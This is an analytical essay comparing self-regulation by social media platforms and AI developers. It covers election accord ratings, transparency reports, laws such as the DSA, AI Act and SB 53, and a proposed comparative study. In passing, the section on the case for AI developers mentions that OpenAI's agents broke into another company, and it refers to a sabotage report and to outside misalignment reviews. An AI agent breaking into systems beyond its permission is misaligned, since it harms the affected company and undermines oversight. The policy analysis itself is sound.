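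Because the groups are small, adding or removing one company can break the tie. Leaving out OpenAI lowers the AI developers' share to 32%, and leaving out X raises the platforms' share to 50%. Counting GitHub as a platform, since it hosts code that its users post, would lower the platforms' share to 35%.

The three chances to report also helped AI developers more. Based on the replies to Senator Warner alone, platforms met 41% of their commitments and AI developers met 31%. OpenAI first mentioned testing its models for risks in December, and Inflection did not reply to Warner. AI developers may have done more work by December, or they may only have described their work better.

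### Counting the companies that belong to both sectors

A researcher has to decide early whether to compare sectors or companies. Among AI developers, OpenAI met all eight commitments in the accord and LG AI Research met none in full. Among social media platforms, TikTok met six and X met one. These gaps within each sector are much larger than any difference between the sectors. A sector average may help a legislator choose which industry to regulate first, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular company, such as TikTok, can be trusted.

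The average also gives LG AI Research as much weight as OpenAI. If each company were weighted by its number of users, the AI developers' result would be close to OpenAI's.

Companies that both run social media platforms and develop AI can make the two sectors appear to differ when they don't. If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were counted in both sectors, platforms would lead by 59% to 53%. The same four companies would raise the platforms' share more because they would make up half of the eight platforms but only a third of the 12 AI developers.

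It is more useful to compare what each of these owners says about its platforms with what it says about its AI products. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Meta's election statement describes labels for AI-generated posts and advertisements but does not describe safeguards for its own chatbot or models. Google's election page explains YouTube's rules on misinformation. Google also marks media that its AI products generate, but the page does not discuss how the company stops people from using those products to make deceptive content.

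Both owners therefore said more about the spread of deceptive content than about its creation. Microsoft showed the opposite pattern in the studies of the White House and EU commitments, where its AI reporting compared better with its rivals' than its platform reporting did. There are too few owners to generalize either pattern to a whole sector.

### How long each sector took

Facebook reached 100 million users in August 2008. ChatGPT did so in about January 2023, according to a widely quoted estimate. Those dates are reasonable starting points for mass use. Mass use of platforms could also be dated from 2006, when MySpace had 100 million accounts, which would add two years to every delay in the platform column.

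The table gives the earliest clear example of each practice and the approximate number of years it took.

| Practice | Social media platforms | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint code | Global Network Initiative, October 2008: 0.2 years | White House commitments, July 2023: 0.5 years |
| Outside check of a joint code | Researchers for the European Commission, on child safety principles, February 2010: 1.5 years | *MIT Technology Review*, on the White House commitments, July 2024: 1.5 years |
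| Transparency report | Google, on government requests, 2010: about 2 years | OpenAI, on covert influence operations, May 2024: 1.3 years |
| Figures on enforcing the company's own rules | YouTube, April 2018: 9.7 years | Anthropic, on banned accounts, early 2025: about 2 years |
| Outside assessor with access inside the company | Global Network Initiative assessments, January 2014: 5.4 years | METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025: 2.8 years |

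AI developers were no faster than social media platforms to agree on a code or to have one checked by outsiders, but they were much faster to adopt the last two practices. The examples are only roughly equivalent. OpenAI's first report, for instance, described particular operations the company had stopped, while Google gave totals by country.

AI developers could also copy practices that platforms had to invent. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) trace platforms' transparency reports to public anger over surveillance, censorship and harmful content. They designed a similar report for AI developers so that it could become normal while the industry was still young. A company that quickly adopts an existing practice has not necessarily made more effort than the company that created it.

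Which sector looks better depends on whether they are compared at the same age or as they are today. AI developers are now almost four years past the start of mass use, a stage Facebook had reached by mid-2012. Bommasani and colleagues report that only six internet and telecommunications companies published transparency reports in 2012, compared with more than 60 in 2015 and 88 technology companies by 2021. A same-age comparison would therefore set today's AI developers against those six companies. But someone choosing between two services today should ignore age, because a safeguard that a company may add years from now doesn't help current users.

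### Different harms leave different records

Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, lists similarities and differences between the two technologies. Social media platforms and AI developers both have to decide what content to allow. But a platform usually acts after someone has posted, and the user can often see that a post or account is gone. An AI developer trains its model to avoid some content before any user sees it, often without telling the user.

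Counting removals would favor platforms over AI developers because it leaves out harm that developers prevent earlier. For example, if a video generator refuses to make a fake video of a candidate, there may be no public trace. If the generator makes the video and a platform later removes it, the platform's published total of removals rises by one.

Outsiders can also see many social media posts, whereas conversations with a chatbot are private. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that nobody outside the companies knew how often chatbots gave wrong medical advice or defamed people. They distinguished between people using AI to harm others, people relying on false answers, and AI producing harmful output that nobody requested. Platforms have long experience of the first problem, since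 their users also harm one another, but that experience is less useful to AI developers when a user relies on a false answer, for example about divorce law.

The scale of harm also differs. One false post about a polling date can reach a million people, and moderators can remove it for all of them at once. A chatbot can give a million people the same wrong date in separate conversations, but no single answer would look like a major incident. The most severe harms in AI developers' safety frameworks, such as help with biological weapons, have no close equivalent on social media platforms.

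Appel thinks that, for regulation, the technologies differ mostly in degree. That may be right for a lawmaker who wants audits or researcher access in both sectors. But one difference is more serious for measurement, because outsiders can see and count the posts a platform removes but not the requests an AI model refuses.

### Government pressure in opposite directions

A fair comparison should also consider how strong a threat of regulation each sector faced. AI developers made their first joint promises in 2023, after governments had spent years arguing about social media. Early social media platforms had much less reason to expect strict rules. The stronger threat may therefore explain some of the AI developers' speed in making promises.

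Governments can also discourage safeguards. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) attributes much of the platforms' retreat to sustained pressure from American conservatives, including hearings at which Representative Jim Jordan attacked companies for discussing content removals with the previous administration. Bernard notes that Donald Trump threatened Mark Zuckerberg with jail after Zuckerberg and his wife made a politically neutral donation to support election offices in 2020.

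The American right pressed platforms to moderate less. AI developers also face accusations of political bias, but in 2026 the Trump administration pressed them to show that they could control their models, asking for internal controls and outside auditors. A platform that kept a safeguard in 2025 may therefore have shown more commitment than a developer that added one in 2026, even if the developer's safeguard was better.

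### When voluntary practices became law

A practice stops being evidence of voluntary self-regulation once a law requires it. The table shows when the DSA, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, began to apply to the largest companies.

| Practice | Social media platforms | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Regular public reports on moderation | August 2023 (DSA) | No equivalent duty in these laws |
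| Assessing and reducing serious risks | August 2023 (DSA) | August 2025 (AI Act) |
| Yearly outside audit | August 2023 (DSA); first reports in late 2024 | No duty in these laws |
| Data for outside researchers | August 2023 for public data; October 2025 for other data (DSA) | No duty in these laws |
| Public summary of training data | No equivalent duty | August 2025 (AI Act) |
| Reporting serious safety incidents to an authority | No equivalent general duty | August 2025 (AI Act); January 2026 (SB 53) |
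| Publishing a safety framework | No equivalent duty | January 2026 (SB 53) |
| Public report with each new advanced model | No equivalent duty | January 2026 (SB 53) |

YouTube published its 2018 enforcement report voluntarily, but its European reports have been required by law since 2023. Safety frameworks likewise became a legal requirement for AI developers in 2026. A study that counts current practices without separating the voluntary from the required would mistake legal compliance for self-regulation in both sectors.

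Excluding everything that is now compulsory would also be unfair, because some laws grew out of voluntary work. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* says that early legislation, including SB 53, was based on companies' own evaluations and safety frameworks. Companies should keep the credit for frameworks they wrote in 2023, but get none if they waited until 2026.

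Laws can also change what companies do voluntarily in other countries. Platformer argues that the DSA helped turn trust and safety from an idealistic project into a matter of compliance, and that platforms could then relax their efforts in the United States, where the law required less. If so, how platforms treat American users is a better measure of what they still do voluntarily than how they treat European users.

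### The case that AI developers have done more

It is hard to find anyone who makes this argument in full, but good evidence supports it. AI developers took about two years to publish figures on enforcing their own rules, while platforms took almost ten. Anthropic has given METR's staff more access than any voluntary platform scheme allowed, and OpenAI has published many of its own failures. Both companies had also set out detailed plans for the American midterm elections by June 2026, when Bernard found that most other large companies had said little or nothing new about AI.

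Comparing the sectors at the same age strengthens this case. In 2012 no social media platform had an outside team with daily access to its internal systems, and few published anything about how they enforced their rules.

The other adjustments weaken the case. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their access agreements after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and after both had signed an accord that called for outside evaluators. The 2026 disclosures also came after the AI Act and SB 53 had created duties to report serious incidents, though OpenAI's public reports may go further than those laws require. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it supports few conclusions about Mistral or about xAI, where Bernard found no clear election policy.

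The access agreements also deal largely with misalignment and automated research, which are not dangers on an ordinary platform. They are evidence that some AI developers will let outsiders study a new kind of risk, but not that these companies do more than platforms about fraud or false election information.

### The case that platforms have done more

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that platforms routinely measured harmful content and that AI companies should do the same. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* likewise recommended that AI developers copy platforms' reports on rule violations and government requests. It also pointed to platforms' established ways of telling users about account restrictions and handling appeals.

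Social media platforms have built much larger systems for dealing with individual users than AI developers have. They employ many thousands of moderators, and some offer researchers tools for searching posts and advertisements. Bommasani and colleagues describe Meta's reports on enforcement, copyright, government requests and widely viewed content as comprehensive and often updated almost in real time. No AI developer has published a comparable record of what happens in its users' conversations.

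But platforms have had over 14 more years than AI developers to build these systems, and European law now requires much of what they've built. Platforms also moderate content partly because advertisers don't want their ads to appear beside abuse.

The quality of the reports is another weakness. Bommasani and colleagues note that platforms largely chose what to measure and how, and that outsiders rarely had enough access to check the results. They also found that new voluntary reporting by major platforms fell steeply after 2021. AI developers were right to borrow the idea of transparency reports, but they would repeat the platforms' mistake if each company used its own definitions.

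Despite their long experience with human posts, platforms may not have adequate rules for AI-generated content either. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined the public pages of the 40 most popular social media platforms and recommended more explicit and comprehensive rules.

The case for platforms is convincing on the routine handling of complaints, appeals and rule-breaking accounts. It was stronger in 2021, when more of that work was voluntary and platforms were still expanding it.

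### One pattern of promise and retreat

Critics of self-regulation mostly think the two sectors are alike. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023) compared the White House commitments to a handshake. Griffin predicted that companies would probably break them, as earlier technology companies had ignored their own rules. Griffin worked for Mozilla, which competes with some of those companies. Stanford CRFM warned the same year that AI developers seemed on track to repeat the secrecy of social media platforms.

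Harris, the former Meta employee, added in 2024 that the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for regulation, and took this as a sign that they didn't trust themselves without it. But a company can trust itself and still want a law that binds its competitors. Harris also warned that lobbyists often try to change "shall" to "may" in the final text of a law, which would make compliance voluntary again.

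Later events give the critics considerable support. Four large platform companies cut their EU disinformation commitments by 31%, and leading AI developers weakened their pledges to stop dangerous work. Axios describes the AI companies' voluntary system as eroding before governments had set up a durable replacement.

The elections accord went through a similar cycle. Its commitments expired at the end of 2024, and Just Security criticised their lack of concrete benchmarks. In June 2026 Verified Voting, an American election group, asked both sectors to commit to the accord for future elections. Bernard could find no updated election plan from Microsoft, which had made several promises before the 2024 vote.

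By October, the complaints covered both sectors. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that senior lawmakers wanted stronger safeguards from both platforms and AI developers. Warner said that companies had failed to keep their promises on deepfakes and wrote to 25 of them, according to *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* (Belmore, 2026). These complaints came from Democratic politicians two weeks before an election and are weaker evidence than a new set of ratings would be.

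*The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) describes leading AI developers reviving an "old playbook" from social media, the special team that handles problems around a vote. This supports the idea that platforms and AI developers share a pattern, although that pattern includes paying attention when an election approaches as well as retreating.

Platforms and AI developers retreated from self-regulation at very different ages, which counts against the idea that every young technology industry goes through the same stages. Platforms' major cuts began around 2022, some 14 years after Facebook reached 100 million users, whereas AI developers weakened important pledges only about three years after ChatGPT reached that number. The retreats were much closer in calendar time, which suggests shared causes such as American politics or competition over AI.

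The causes differed, however. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter explains much of the change there, while AI developers' pledges to pause become harder to keep as competing models improve. Developers also expanded outside access in the same year that they weakened those pledges. "Promise and retreat" describes the history of particular commitments well, but not everything that either sector did.

### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

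The table shows which sector each kind of evidence appears to favour and the main reason to doubt that result.

| Evidence | Sector that appears ahead | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Elections accord | Neither | Small groups, and ratings of what companies said |
| Speed of adopting practices | AI developers | They could copy platforms |
| Outside access | AI developers, mainly Anthropic | No common standard; different risks |
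| Number of safety staff | Platforms | Moderators and researchers do different work |
| Kept or withdrawn promises | Neither | No shared list of promises |
| Leaks and court records | AI developers | Platforms have had longer to be sued |
| Undercover tests | Unknown | No comparable series of tests for AI developers |

Assessments agree more often about what companies say than about what they do. Google met all eight commitments in the elections accord, scored well on the White House commitments and came near the top of the platform index. These results confirm that Google documents its policies thoroughly, but because they come from similar material, they are not three independent signs that its products are safe.

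Undercover tests sometimes contradict the documents. X met only one of the eight election commitments, fell furthest in the platform index and had cut its safety staff sharply. Yet in INACH's hate speech tests of late 2025, X removed almost twice as large a share of the reported posts as Google's YouTube. Both results can be right, because the tests covered hate speech while the accord covered AI in elections. But Google's answers to a senator are not a reliable way to predict how YouTube will treat a complaint.

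OpenAI's results are inconsistent, even though they all come from documents. The company met every election commitment and came first on the White House commitments, but it scored below average on the 2025 transparency index, which also covers training data and computing power. OpenAI was much more willing to describe its safeguards than how it built its models.

### A study that could decide between them

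A better study would put the same questions to both sectors. In March 2026, Warner (2026) sent companies two lists of requested measures, six for makers of AI and editing tools and ten for platforms. MeriTalk's *Warner Urges Tech Firms to Crack Down on Election Deepfakes* (2026) names the 17 companies that received them. Two requests appear on both lists: to give victims of impersonation a way to report it, and to actively look for impersonation campaigns and contact their victims. Other requests complement each other, since Warner asked AI companies to mark generated media and platforms to screen uploads for those marks.

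Researchers could turn these requests into shared indicators. Volunteers would let testers imitate them as candidates in a fictional election, so that no real voter would be misled.

| Question | Test of an AI developer | Test of a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company mark AI content? | Generate a harmless image and look for a mark | Upload a marked image and look for a label |
| Does it stop deception? | Ask for a fake statement by the volunteer | Post a fake statement to a small group of testers |
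| Can a victim get help? | The volunteer reports the fake and times the reply | The same |
| Does it block too much? | Ask for obvious satire | Post obvious satire |
| How much harm remains? | Check a random sample of conversations | Check a random sample of what users see |

As in any undercover test of AI developers, the testers would need to use ordinary accounts, keep the test dates secret and get general permission in advance. They should run each test at several different times, including long before an election. The satire would show whether a company blocks everything political.

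The team that collects the evidence can fairly easily hide the company's identity by removing company and product names before a separate team of coders scores the evidence. The sector is harder to hide, because a chatbot's refusal looks very different from a deleted post. The first team could rewrite the evidence in neutral terms, such as "the company acted within two hours and gave a reason". The coders should then guess the sector, and the researchers should check whether the guesses affected the scores.

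Filling in the last row of the table requires the companies' cooperation or a legal order, because outsiders cannot see private conversations or personal feeds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies could estimate harm from a small sample, with software selecting cases for human experts to judge. An outside body should draw the sample and protect users' privacy. Since a chatbot's answer and a post in a feed are different units, the researchers could report harm per 10,000 hours of use, with separate figures for severe and minor harms.

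The risk of a rare catastrophe would need a separate assessment, which the researchers should not average with the results on election fakes.

The small number of companies limits what even a good study could prove. With four companies that only run platforms and four that only develop AI, there are 70 possible sets of four top scorers. If sector made no difference, the chance of all four AI developers outscoring all four platforms would be one in 70, so that result would be fairly strong evidence of a difference. But if one platform outscored one AI developer, the chance of a result at least that favourable to AI developers would be two in 70, and further exceptions would soon make the evidence unconvincing.

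Companies that operate in both sectors allow a second comparison, between each company's scores as a platform and as an AI developer. Suppose the study covered five such companies and each scored higher as an AI developer. If each company were equally likely to score higher in either role, the probability that all five would score higher as AI developers would be (1/2)⁵, or one in 32. Testing each company a thousand times would make its scores more precise but would not increase the number of companies.

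To learn what companies do voluntarily, researchers should run the tests both where laws require a safeguard and where they do not. They should also start before the next joint accord, because the Brennan Center had no earlier ratings to compare its results with.

Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish their weights and a rule for deciding which sector does better. A sensible rule would require one sector to lead on both safeguards and remaining harm, both among separately owned companies and among platforms and AI developers that share an owner. The lead should also hold when any single company is removed, unlike the tie in the elections accord, which breaks if either OpenAI or X is removed.
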